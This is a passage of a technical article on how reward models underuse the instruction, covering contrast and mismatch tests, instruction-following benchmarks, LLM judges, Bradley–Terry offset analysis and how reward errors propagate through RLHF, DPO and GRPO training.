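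This is compatible with the large falls in the mismatch test, because deleting an instruction is different from replacing it. A worked solution usually repeats the important numbers and states what it is trying to find, so a reader can still follow it and check the arithmetic without the problem. Replacing the problem with one about something else introduces an obvious contradiction.

The subject of the conversation also matters. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced each HelpSteer2 prompt with a single generic instruction. In the older Skywork model, the slope between human ratings and scores fell from 0.46 to 0.10, so for these conversations the model needed the prompt to tell better responses from worse ones. In Tulu 3, the slope fell only from 0.30 to 0.23, the same as with wrong prompts.

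Reward models that check only whether a solution is internally consistent could reward a correct solution to a slightly different problem. If a question is about 12 apples and the response solves it for 21, the answer is wrong even though the reasoning is sound. Testing reward models with the whole problem deleted cannot show how often they miss this kind of error.

### A good answer to a neighbouring instruction

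LLMBar, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2023, is closer to the original contrast pairs. Each of its 419 items has an instruction and two responses, and people checked which response follows the instruction. In its Neighbor subset, the wrong response answers a similar instruction. Response consistency makes the same comparison, but in the Neighbor subset the wrong response often looks more polished than the right one, by design.

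Recent scores are available for a broader group of items. LLMBar supplies most of the Chat Hard section of RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%. RewardBench 2 has a related section, Focus, which tests whether a reward model prefers responses that stay on topic. Guessing there gives 25%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report both for their six models:

| Reward model | Random-prompt test | Chat Hard | Focus |
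|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, older (Llama 3.1) | 98% | 89% | 94% |
| URM | 99% | 85% | 97% |
| Skywork, newer (Qwen3) | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| DPA | 94% | 68% | 75% |
| ArmoRM | 99% | 67% | 73% |
| Tulu 3 | 88% | 56% | 51% |

The best three models do well on all three tests, so the strongest small reward models can often reject a tempting answer to the wrong question. ArmoRM had the largest average fall under random prompts but still got a third of the Chat Hard items wrong, which shows that a reward model can easily detect an unrelated response and still prefer a polished one that misses the point.

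Chat Hard also includes other kinds of difficult pair, so these figures are only a rough guide to performance on Neighbor. Wen and colleagues found that the best language models used as judges get nearly everything right on LLMBar as a whole.

### Missing one requirement

Suppose an instruction asks for a product description in a formal tone, under 100 words, that doesn't mention the price. A response that mentions the price may still be an excellent answer to the same instruction without the price condition. This makes it much like the wrong response in a contrast pair, which is a good answer to a very similar instruction.

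*IF-RewardBench* consists of such cases. It has 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 requirements each. For each instruction, a single language model wrote eight responses so that their styles would be similar. Two people judged each response against any requirement that a program could not check. One response ranks above another only if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more. The team also removed pairs that differed much in style or writing quality, so a reward model can't rely much on style in the 9,145 comparisons that remain.

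The score is Kendall's rank correlation. If a model puts $C$ pairs in the right order and $D$ pairs in the wrong order, then without ties

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Guessing gives a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$. This conversion is approximate for Wen and colleagues' results, because they use a version of $\tau$ that corrects for ties.

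The best dedicated reward model, a newer Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.133, which means it ranked about 57% of pairs correctly. The others, including several much larger models, scored lower. Scores were lowest when the requirements came from a system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions for the whole conversation. No dedicated reward model scored above 0.054 in that case.

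Results on RewardBench 2 are similar. Its Precise IF section tests requirements that a program can check, such as answering without using a certain letter. The six models from the mismatch test scored between 30% and 49%, compared with 25% for guessing. The older Skywork model scored 94% on Focus but 41% on Precise IF.

To pass these tests, a reward model must detect the requirement and also check whether the response meets it. A model may detect that the user wants fewer than 100 words and still fail to count them. Some of the errors are therefore failures to check the response, and the scores don't distinguish these from failures to use the instruction. Both kinds of failure have the same effect on training, because a response that breaks the rule can score as well as one that follows it.

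### Do language-model judges do better?

A reward model with a single numerical output is called a scalar reward model. The alternative is to ask a general language model to act as judge, either by rating a response or by choosing between two. Shen and colleagues had found GPT-4 far better than their reward models on contrast pairs. On *IF-RewardBench*, the gap remains for the strongest judges but not for weaker ones:

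| Model | Type | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in the right order (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general judge | 0.513 | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | general judge | 0.456 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | general judge | 0.288 | 64% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | scalar reward model | 0.133 | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | general judge | 0.129 | 56% |
| RRM-32B | reward model that reasons in text | 0.072 | 54% |
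| Llama 3.3 70B | general judge | 0.054 | 53% |

Some judges did worse than a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion, and RRM-32B, whose developers trained it specifically to reason before judging. The benchmark dates from March 2026 and newer judges have since appeared, so the best judges available now would probably score higher.

Like GPT-4 in 2023, the judges also had the advantage of seeing two responses side by side. Wen and colleagues tried a second method, giving the judge a checklist of requirements, each of which it decides on separately. With the checklist, GLM-4.6, an open model, rose from 0.270 to 0.422, and Llama 3.3 from 0.054 to 0.238. Gemini 3 Pro, tested only with the checklist, reached 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people. GLM-4.6 dropped from 0.422 to 0.284 when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off. Judges evidently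 have difficulty both finding the requirements in a long instruction and working through them.

*MCJudgeBench* (2026) extends the checklist approach by labelling each requirement as met, partly met or not met. It also adds altered versions of the response that should receive the same judgement. Together, these test whether a judge can spot a broken requirement and ignore irrelevant changes.

Judges don't have this lead on easier contrasts. On HelpSteer, the three open judges passed the random-prompt test on 86% to 96% of responses, while most scalar models passed it on 97% to 99%. The judges' coarse 1-to-5 scale may be one reason. They gave most HelpSteer2 responses nearly full marks, which leaves little room to separate good from very good.

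Reward models and LLM judges are also close on ordinary preferences. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared models from 2024. GPT-4o came first with an overall score of 0.738, but a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.693, slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 70B as a judge. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests on HelpSteer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 36% of pairs as ties and agreed with the human raters on 75% of the rest. ArmoRM reached 76% on half of the same prompts. Strong judges have an advantage mainly when the right choice depends on a particular detail of the instruction.

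### Rewordings that should change nothing

A reward model could react to small changes in an instruction because it is unstable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore also scored each response under three rewordings of its own prompt, again written by Qwen3-8B. A larger language model judged that 90% of the rewordings kept the task the same.

Rewording the prompt moved scores by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average, in either direction. Even sub-questions, which produced some of the smallest falls, lowered scores by five to eight times as much. The models therefore distinguish a change of wording from a change of task fairly well, at least when the paraphrases are tidy.

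In reWordBench, Wu and colleagues reworded responses as well as instructions, and reward models' accuracy dropped substantially even under minor changes, in some cases to below chance. The two findings are compatible, because rewording only the prompt may shift the scores of both responses together without changing their order. Rewording the responses can shift each score separately, and when the scores are nearly equal, a small shift in one is enough to reverse their order.

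When two responses in the harder tests differ by one missed requirement, a rewording may shift the score at least as much as the missed requirement does. A reward model might then rank the pair correctly with one phrasing of the instruction and incorrectly with another.

### Why the 2023 scores are not a baseline

These results come from different tests, so they don't show a rise from about 50% in 2023 to 99% today. The random-prompt test uses unrelated instructions, and nobody gave it to the 2023 models, which might also have passed it. LLMBar differs from the 2023 benchmark by making the wrong response look better, and *IF-RewardBench* differs because its wrong responses miss a requirement instead of following a second instruction.

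The models differ too. Shen and colleagues trained most of theirs on one narrow dataset at a time, while the newer models started from better language models and learned from broad collections of conversations. Any of these differences could explain the higher scores.

The strongest open reward models would probably beat chance on the old pairs by a wide margin, since they reject most of the polished but misdirected answers in Chat Hard. But nothing in the newer results suggests that they would match GPT-4's 95% to 96%. The largest gap in the evidence is still pairs like RAM and ROM, in which one neutral word changes the answer and both responses are equally well written. The most similar cases in the new tests are missed requirements, which current scalar reward models handle worst.

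## Why does preference training leave the instruction underused?

The Bradley–Terry loss requires only that the preferred response in each pair score higher than the other. Both responses usually address the same instruction, so a reward model can often rank them correctly by length, detail or polish alone. When it can, the loss doesn't penalize the model for ignoring the instruction.

The loss permits this neglect but doesn't force it. Both Skywork models learned from preference pairs, and they reject most polished answers to the wrong question. An explanation has to cover these successes as well as the failures. It can start from the sum introduced with the mismatch test:

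$$r(x,y)=c(x)+g(y)+m(x,y).$$

Here $c(x)$ is the prompt offset, $g(y)$ the prompt-free part of the reward and $m(x,y)$ the matching part. Training treats the three differently.

### The loss never compares two instructions

For two responses to the same instruction, the difference in score is

$$\begin{aligned} r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l) &= \big[c(x)+g(y_w)+m(x,y_w)\big]-\big[c(x)+g(y_l)+m(x,y_l)\big]\\ &= \big[g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big]+\big[m(x,y_w)-m(x,y_l)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

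The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same instruction $x$. An offset $c(x)$ added to both scores cancels, so every choice of $c(x)$ gives the same loss. Instruction consistency and the mismatch test compare scores under two different instructions, so the offsets don't cancel.

A reward model could therefore rank the responses to every instruction perfectly and still score at chance on instruction consistency. The 49.4% that Shen and colleagues measured does not necessarily mean that training failed to teach the model to rank responses to the same instruction.

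The offsets would have to be very large to produce that result on their own. Suppose the right instruction always adds $\delta$ to the score, and the difference between the two offsets follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Instruction consistency is then $\Phi(\delta/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $s$ is twice $\delta$, the model is still right 69% of the time. Instruction consistency drops to 52% only when $s$ is about twenty times $\delta$. Offsets also cannot explain the 53.6% on response consistency, where they cancel, so the matching part must have been small too.

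Although the loss doesn't constrain the offsets, they aren't random in trained models. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models and averaged their scores. They then used a linear formula to predict each prompt's average from the prompt's embedding. For one reward model, the formula explained 46% to 59% of the variation on new prompts, depending on which language model had written the responses. Some of that variation reflects real differences in quality, because language models answer some prompts better than others. But the formula should have failed if the offsets were large and arbitrary.

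If the offset is smooth, two instructions with similar embeddings should have fairly similar offsets, which would mostly cancel in a contrast-pair comparison. This is another reason to doubt that offsets alone kept instruction consistency at 50%.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2 into a shorter and a longer half. All 17 released reward models they tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings were nearly the same for both halves.

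### Ratings do fix the offset

Some developers train reward models to predict ratings instead of preferences, usually by minimising the squared error. Let $e_i$ be the score of response $i$ minus its rating, and $\bar e$ the average of these errors over the $n$ responses to one prompt. The loss for that prompt splits into two terms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-\bar e)^2+\bar e^{\,2}.$$

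Adding $c$ to every score leaves the first term unchanged and turns the second into $(\bar e+c)^2$. The loss is therefore lowest when the average score for the prompt equals its average rating, so the loss now determines the offset.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the second term by training small reward models with and without it on the same data. They measured the share of variation in scores that was between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. This share is close to zero for the human ratings in HelpSteer2. With both terms, it was 35% at 0.6 billion parameters and 33% at 1.7 billion. Without the second term, it was 47% and 46%. Training on ratings reduced the excess variation between prompts but left much of it.

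### Ranking a pair without the instruction

The prompt-free part of the reward can change which of two responses to an instruction scores higher, unlike an offset, which adds the same amount to both. In an ordinary preference pair, both responses are usually about the right subject, so their matching parts may be nearly equal. The difference between their prompt-free parts, $g(y_w)-g(y_l)$, then determines which response scores higher.

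A reward model could ignore the instruction entirely and still do as well on ordinary preference pairs as the reward models in the 2023 study. Suppose the preferred response is the longer one in 75% of pairs, and a reward model scores only length. It gets about the same accuracy as those models, 75%. On a contrast pair, it prefers the longer response under both instructions, which is right for one and wrong for the other, so its response consistency is 50%. Instruction consistency compares the same response's scores under the two instructions, and these are exactly tied because the response's length hasn't changed. Shen and colleagues' formula would count the tie as a failure, but any tiny random variation in the scores would break the ties evenly and give 50%.

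Length is a realistic example of a feature that a reward model can use without the instruction. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive responses, which are also longer. But length is only one of many such features. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests on HelpSteer, it accounted for at most 12% of the variation in scores among responses to the same prompt, and for almost none in two of the six main models.

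Such a shortcut also weakens the training signal for everything else. In the example, the length scorer does best when it gives the longer response a lead of $\log 3\approx 1.10$, which puts the chance that people prefer it at 75%. This lowers the average loss from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.56. The push that a pair exerts on the scores is $1-\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the lead of the preferred response. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal. Once the model has learned length, the push falls to 0.25 on the pairs that length ranks correctly and rises to 0.75 on the others. If a shortcut ranks a share $p$ of the pairs correctly, the average push is

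$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p).$$

At 75%, this is 0.375, so a feature that would help equally on every pair still gets three quarters of its original push. Length alone would slow learning the match but not stop it. A combination of prompt-free features that ranked 95% of pairs correctly would leave a push of 0.095, less than a fifth of the original.

The training data seldom penalize a reward model for ignoring the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that there are so many possible responses that two training examples rarely share one. If "Random Access Memory" were preferred to "Read-Only Memory" for a question about RAM, and the reverse for a question about ROM, no score that ignores the prompt could rank both pairs correctly. When each response appears under only one instruction, such a score can in principle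 fit every label.

### How large is the prompt-free part?

The prompt-free part needs a definition before it can be measured, because the three-part sum is not unique. Moving all of $g(y)$ into $m(x,y)$ would not change any score.

Averaging a response's score over many prompts is an unreliable solution because offsets and extreme scores can distort the average. Mao and colleagues give an example with two responses. Under one prompt in a thousand, the first response scores a million and the second scores 0. Under all other prompts, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. The averages are about 1,000 and 1, so the first response looks far better even though it scores lower under 999 of every 1,000 prompts.

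Mao and colleagues therefore average preferences instead of scores. Write $\Delta r(x)$ for the first response's lead under prompt $x$. Their prompt-free lead is the number $\Delta g$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x)-\Delta g\big)\big]=\tfrac12.$$

Subtracting $\Delta g$ leaves the reward model with no overall preference between the two responses when the prompt is unknown. If the lead is 2 under one prompt and 0 under another, and both count equally, then $\Delta g=1$. In the example with the million-point score, $\Delta g$ is close to $-1$, which correctly favours the second response. A computer finds $\Delta g$ by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

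The result depends on which prompts enter the average. Ideally, each prompt's weight would be proportional to how likely it is to have produced the two responses. Nobody can calculate this for most datasets, so Mao and colleagues give the real prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among other prompts. That fixed weight affects how much of the score they classify as prompt-free. If the real prompt had all the weight, they would classify the entire lead as prompt-free.

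Their most direct measurement, which doesn't need this definition, used QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, and two of its training datasets. For each preference pair, they calculated the lead under the real prompt and under prompts drawn at random. The leads under random prompts still centred on the original values, so on average the model scored the same response higher by about the same amount whatever the prompt was.

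This is compatible with the mismatch test, in which wrong prompts lower scores by several standard deviations. If two responses score 5 and 4 under their own prompt and 1 and 0 under an unrelated one, each score has fallen by four points, but the first response still leads by one. Tulu 3 came close to this pattern on HelpSteer2, but the other five models in that test did not.

QRM was not among those six models, and Mao and colleagues used pairs from its training data, so it may have partly memorized which responses won. Their measurement shows that a well-performing reward model can rank pairs while using the prompt very little, but not that most current reward models do.

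### Watching the shortcut develop

Mao and colleagues also tracked the two parts during training. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on pairs from SHP, a collection of preferences between Reddit answers, selected so that the preferred answer was longer in 80% of pairs. Under standard training, the prompt-dependent part of the lead grew gradually. The prompt-free part grew much faster in pairs where the longer answer was better, and fell in pairs where the shorter one was better. A model learning to favour length would be expected to show this pattern.

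Another experiment made the correct ranking depend on the prompt. For half the pairs in SHP, it added a copy with the labels reversed. The copy's prompt ended with a request for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever made the originally rejected answer the better one. A score that ignores the prompt cannot rank both versions of a pair correctly. The prompt-free part still came to dominate the lead, and it favoured the answers people had originally rejected.

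Accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over its sections, was 46.4% after training with the added examples, compared with 52.0% after training on the original pairs alone. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the added examples being easier, since they depend only on length, whereas the original preferences depend on many things. Training on data that contradict a prompt-free rule doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to use the prompt well, though a model with 1 billion parameters may find this harder than a larger one.

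The standard reward models that Mao and colleagues trained for comparison show the same divide on a larger scale. Trained on 300,000 preference pairs from a broad collection, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3 scored 93% on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions but 50%, the chance level, on Chat Hard. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 90% and 49%. These results resemble the invented length scorer's, although not every Chat Hard item includes a tempting answer to the wrong question.

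Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a real score may not be a simple sum of its parts. A reward model might, for instance, multiply its judgement of how well the response matches the prompt by the response's length. In a simulation of this case, their method still correctly gave a smaller prompt-free lead to most pairs in which the preferred response was shorter, but the values were imprecise. They consider the extracted matching part too inaccurate to use directly as a reward, and they use the prompt-free part only to decide which examples to train on first.

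### Do ratings teach the match better?

If free offsets were the main problem, training on ratings should largely solve it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the two approaches in matched runs. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, whose responses also have ratings. They ran each training method five times with different random seeds, then gave every model the mismatch test with four random prompts.

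Regression on ratings gave average falls of 2.51 and 2.75 standard deviations for the two sizes, compared with 1.88 and 2.00 for the Bradley–Terry loss. At both sizes, every regression run had a larger fall than every Bradley–Terry run. The Bradley–Terry models were no worse at ordinary comparisons, and they were better at the smaller size.

Training settings explain part of the difference, because the two main methods were tuned separately. With the same settings, regression still led by 0.40 to 0.69 standard deviations.

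Four variants help identify the cause. The first uses regression on only the difference between the two ratings, which leaves the offset as free as the Bradley–Terry loss does. The second gives each pair the average rating of some other pair, so training fixes the offsets at the wrong values. The third keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but requires a larger margin when the ratings differ more. The fourth uses regression with a target of 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other.

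| Training target | Fall, 0.6B | Fall, 1.7B | Ordinary accuracy, 0.6B | Ordinary accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 2.51 | 2.75 | 69% | 74% |
| Preferences (Bradley–Terry) | 1.88 | 2.00 | 73% | 75% |
| Difference in ratings only | 2.30 | 2.38 | 72% | 77% |
| Ratings with shuffled averages | 2.20 | 2.91 | 70% | 76% |
| Bradley–Terry with rating differences | 2.34 | 2.60 | 73% | 75% |
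| 1 for preferred, 0 for other | 0.71 | 1.95 | 65% | 75% |

Fixing the offset doesn't account for most of the improvement. Training on rating differences alone, which leaves the offset free, produced larger falls than Bradley–Terry at both model sizes. Shuffled averages gave the largest fall at 1.7 billion parameters. The 1-or-0 target also fixes the level of the scores, but gave the smallest falls.

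The unit of measurement makes the offset look more important than it is. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divide the fall by the spread of all scores, which includes the variation between prompts, so a model with widely varying offsets gets a smaller number for the same fall. Dividing instead by the spread among responses to the same prompt roughly corrects for this, and fixing the offset then makes hardly any difference. The falls become about 3.1 and 3.4 for ratings, 3.2 and 3.2 for rating differences, and 2.5 and 2.9 for Bradley–Terry.

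The methods with larger falls also share information about how much better one response is than the other. A preference label is the same whether the rejected response is slightly worse or fails to answer the question at all. Ratings distinguish these cases, so a response that misses the question can produce a much larger error than one that is slightly less clear. This could strengthen the training signal for learning whether a response matches its instruction, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

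Among released models, the choice of training target matters less than other differences. The older Skywork model scored highest on Chat Hard and Tulu 3 scored lowest, though both learned from preferences. ArmoRM, URM and DPA, which learned from ratings, scored between them. The developers used different data and base models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the target, but it shows that a model can learn to use the instruction well from preferences.

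### Why unrelated instructions are easier

The offset derivation shows what the loss leaves undetermined. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note, it doesn't predict how well a reward model will do on mismatched prompts, because a trained network may still learn sensible values there. Their small Bradley–Terry models picked the right prompt over all four random ones for 91% and 95% of responses, compared with 20% by chance.

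The matching part can be split into a coarse component, which reflects whether the response is about the right subject, and a fine one, which reflects whether it meets the exact request. Some invented scores illustrate why the same reward model can do well on random prompts and poorly on contrast pairs. Suppose the matching part is 5 for an exact answer, 4.7 for a good answer to a very similar instruction, and 1 for an answer to an unrelated one. Suppose also that the offsets and the prompt-free parts each vary with a standard deviation of 1.

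Replacing the right prompt with an unrelated one lowers the score by 4 points on average. Differences between offsets are almost never large enough to cancel this, so the model prefers the right prompt more than 99% of the time. On a contrast pair, matching the prompt adds only 0.3 points to the score. The model then scores about 58% on both instruction consistency, where offsets interfere, and response consistency, where the prompt-free parts of the score interfere.

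Measurements of current models agree with the first half of this explanation. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski separated the influences on the scores, whether a response was paired with its own prompt mattered 4 to 18 times as much as which response it was. Swapping one wrong prompt for another mattered about as much as changing the response. Variation of that size is small compared with the effect of an unrelated prompt, but it could easily hide the effect of a single changed word.

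Preference pairs are a poor source for learning the coarse component. If both responses are equally on topic, this component adds the same amount to both scores and cancels, just as the offset does. Reward models probably get much of it from the language models they start from, which have already learned from ordinary text which answers tend to follow which questions. By comparison, 6,667 preference pairs would be a small dataset for learning this from scratch.

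Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, which they label as speculation, for why scores are comparable across prompts. Preference datasets contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so a model may generalise best by using one scale for all of them. Some responses, such as refusals, may also receive low scores under almost every prompt, which gives different prompts a common reference point. One could add a third explanation, which is that some pairs include a response that misses the question. The two responses then differ in how well they match the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss does reward the model for scoring the mismatched response lower.

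But pretraining doesn't guarantee this result. With the 1-or-0 target, the 0.6-billion-parameter model picked the right prompt for only 60% of responses, although it started from the same language model and trained on the same pairs as the others. It was also the worst at ordinary comparisons, so the 1-or-0 target may just have been a poor way to train a small model.

### Other explanations

Shen and colleagues blame over-optimisation during reward model training, by which they mean that the reward model fits its training data too closely, not that a policy later exploits its errors. This explanation is more plausible if the model learns rules that work for the kind of comparison in its training data and fail elsewhere than if it memorises individual examples. Memorisation should have made accuracy poor on new pairs from the same datasets, but accuracy was 75.6%, and the team stopped training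 when accuracy on held-out data peaked. Replacing words in the training responses with synonyms, which was meant to reduce over-optimisation, raised response consistency by only about three points and instruction consistency by about four.

Mismatched responses are unfamiliar to the reward model. Nearly every response in its training data is paired with the instruction it was written for, so its scores for other combinations depend on how it generalises. But unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why reward models detect unrelated prompts much more reliably than missed details. A recipe under a question about tax law is at least as unusual as an answer about ROM under a question about RAM. Detection depends on whether the unfamiliar case differs from the familiar ones in a way the model has learned to use.

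Similar instructions may also look alike inside the network. The last layer of a scalar reward model usually calculates the score as a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the instruction and response together. If $h(x,y)$ is that list of numbers and $w$ the weights, then

$$\big|r(x_A,y)-r(x_B,y)\big|=\big|w\cdot\big(h(x_A,y)-h(x_B,y)\big)\big|\le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h(x_A,y)-h(x_B,y)\rVert.$$

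Nearly identical representations therefore force nearly identical scores. Shen and colleagues chose instructions that were close together in an embedding, but the embedding came from a separate program, and the reward model's representations could have been further apart. The experiment in which "best" became "worst" shows that changing one word can change the representations enough to reorder many responses. One could test whether similar representations explain the confusion by training a simple classifier on them to tell which of the two instructions the reward model had received. If the classifier could distinguish instructions that the score did not, the representations would contain the information and the final weights would not be using it.

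Noisy labels may weaken the fine component further. If a share $p$ of people prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when that response's reward is higher by $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. A flaw that 95% of people penalise then lowers the reward by 2.94 points, while one that only 60% penalise lowers it by 0.41. When raters overlook a missed requirement, or disagree about how much it matters, the model learns a small penalty for it even with unlimited data.

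Such disagreement is common in HelpSteer2. Of its 8,677 training pairs, 1,911 were ties. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept 6,667 pairs, and in 18% of those the preferred response was rated no more helpful than the other. Nobody has shown how many of these close calls depended on a detail of the instruction. The noise would also have to act mainly through the training data, since people gave the expected answer on about 82% of the contrast pairs even without looking anything up.

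## Which of these errors change the trained policy?

An error in the reward changes the trained policy if it alters the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt. Errors in the prompt-free part and the matching part of the reward can do this, but a prompt offset can't, because it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. A prompt offset can still make training noisier and change which examples developers keep when they filter data.

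### The policy that training aims for

Write $J(\pi)$ for the RLHF objective on a single prompt $x$: the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. To find the policy that maximises it, take the starting probability of each response, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

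To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and substitute the result into the objective. The terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

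Adding an offset $c(x)$ to every score under the prompt multiplies each term in the numerator and in $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states as a lemma that two rewards have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt. The paper introduced DPO, a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

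The odds between two responses show what does matter:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Only the difference in reward appears, and because of the exponential, a small difference can have a large effect.

### An invented example

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time and gives the answer to a neighbouring question the other 10%. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under various rewards would be:

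| Reward for the right answer | Reward for the neighbouring answer | Right answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 5.6 | 5.8 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 99% |

In the top row, the starting odds of 9 to 1 shrink by a factor of $e^{2}\approx 7.4$, to about 1.2 to 1. The next row adds 5 to both scores, which doesn't change the result. If the reward model can't tell the two answers apart and scores them equally, the policy keeps its starting odds. This does no damage here, but it also doesn't correct the mistakes the policy already makes.

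The size of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, set by $\beta$, matters as much as the reward error. If $\beta$ were 0.05 instead of 0.1, training on the rewards in the top row would reduce the probability of the right answer to 14%.

In the earlier invented example of a prompt-free error, the reward model scored "Random Access Memory" half a point above "Read-Only Memory" under both questions. With the same starting probabilities and $\beta=0.1$, training would raise the probability of the right answer from 90% to 99.9% on the RAM question and cut it from 90% to 6% on the ROM question. Adding the prompt offset that let this reward model pass both consistency comparisons would leave the policy just as bad at the ROM question.

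### Methods that remove the offset

Best-of-$n$ selection draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. An offset raises all $n$ scores equally, so selection keeps the same response.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, also removes the offset. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and the algorithm converts their rewards into advantages, which determine how strongly to encourage or discourage each response. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula that the Chinese company DeepSeek used:

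$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

An offset raises $r_i$ and the group mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so it cancels out of the advantage. Lambert notes that the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with other responses to the same prompt. The offset also cancels in two related algorithms: RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses, and ReMax, which subtracts the reward of the policy's most predictable response.

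But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify other errors. If two responses score 0.60 and 0.61, their advantages are $-1$ and $+1$, the same as for scores of 0.10 and 0.90. When a reward model scores a right answer and a near miss almost equally, an arbitrary difference of 0.01 can determine which one the algorithm encourages. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticises GRPO for this instability when rewards within a group are similar.

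### When the offset makes training harder

Reinforcement learning estimates from samples how to change the policy. For each response, it multiplies the reward by $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, the direction that makes the response more likely. An offset adds nothing to the average of these estimates, because the probabilities of all responses always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[c(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=c(x)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=c(x)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

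Adding the same amount to every reward can make the gradient estimate much noisier, though. Imagine a policy that picks each of two responses half the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. If a single parameter controls the log-odds between them, the gradient estimate from one sampled response is either 0.5 or 0, with an average of 0.25. Adding 10 to both rewards changes the estimates to 5.5 and $-5$. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation rises from 0.25 to 5.25.

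PPO reduces this noise with a value function, a second network that learns to predict the reward the policy will get. Training then uses the difference between the actual and predicted reward. Since Hasanaliyev and colleagues could predict about half of the variation in average rewards from the prompt alone, a value function should learn much of the offset. *Direct Preference Optimization* says that a value function can be hard to train, however. A simpler option is to subtract the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt, which removes the offset exactly. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) does this before running PPO.

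It is less clear how much the noise matters in practice. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that destructive, high-variance updates are much less likely in RLHF than in traditional reinforcement learning. In its comparison of PPO settings, the setting with no bias and the most variance earned the highest reward.

Offsets can also interfere when rewards are scaled across a batch. Hu and colleagues propose an algorithm that draws one response per prompt, subtracts the batch's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. A response can then get a positive advantage just because its prompt has a high offset, even if it answers that prompt poorly. The updates caused by the offsets still average out over many samples, but the offsets also inflate the standard deviation, which shrinks the differences in advantage between responses to the same prompt.

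The effect of this shrinking depends on the penalty for drifting. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Hu and colleagues include the penalty in the reward before dividing, so both shrink together. Dividing only the reward has the same effect as raising $\beta$.

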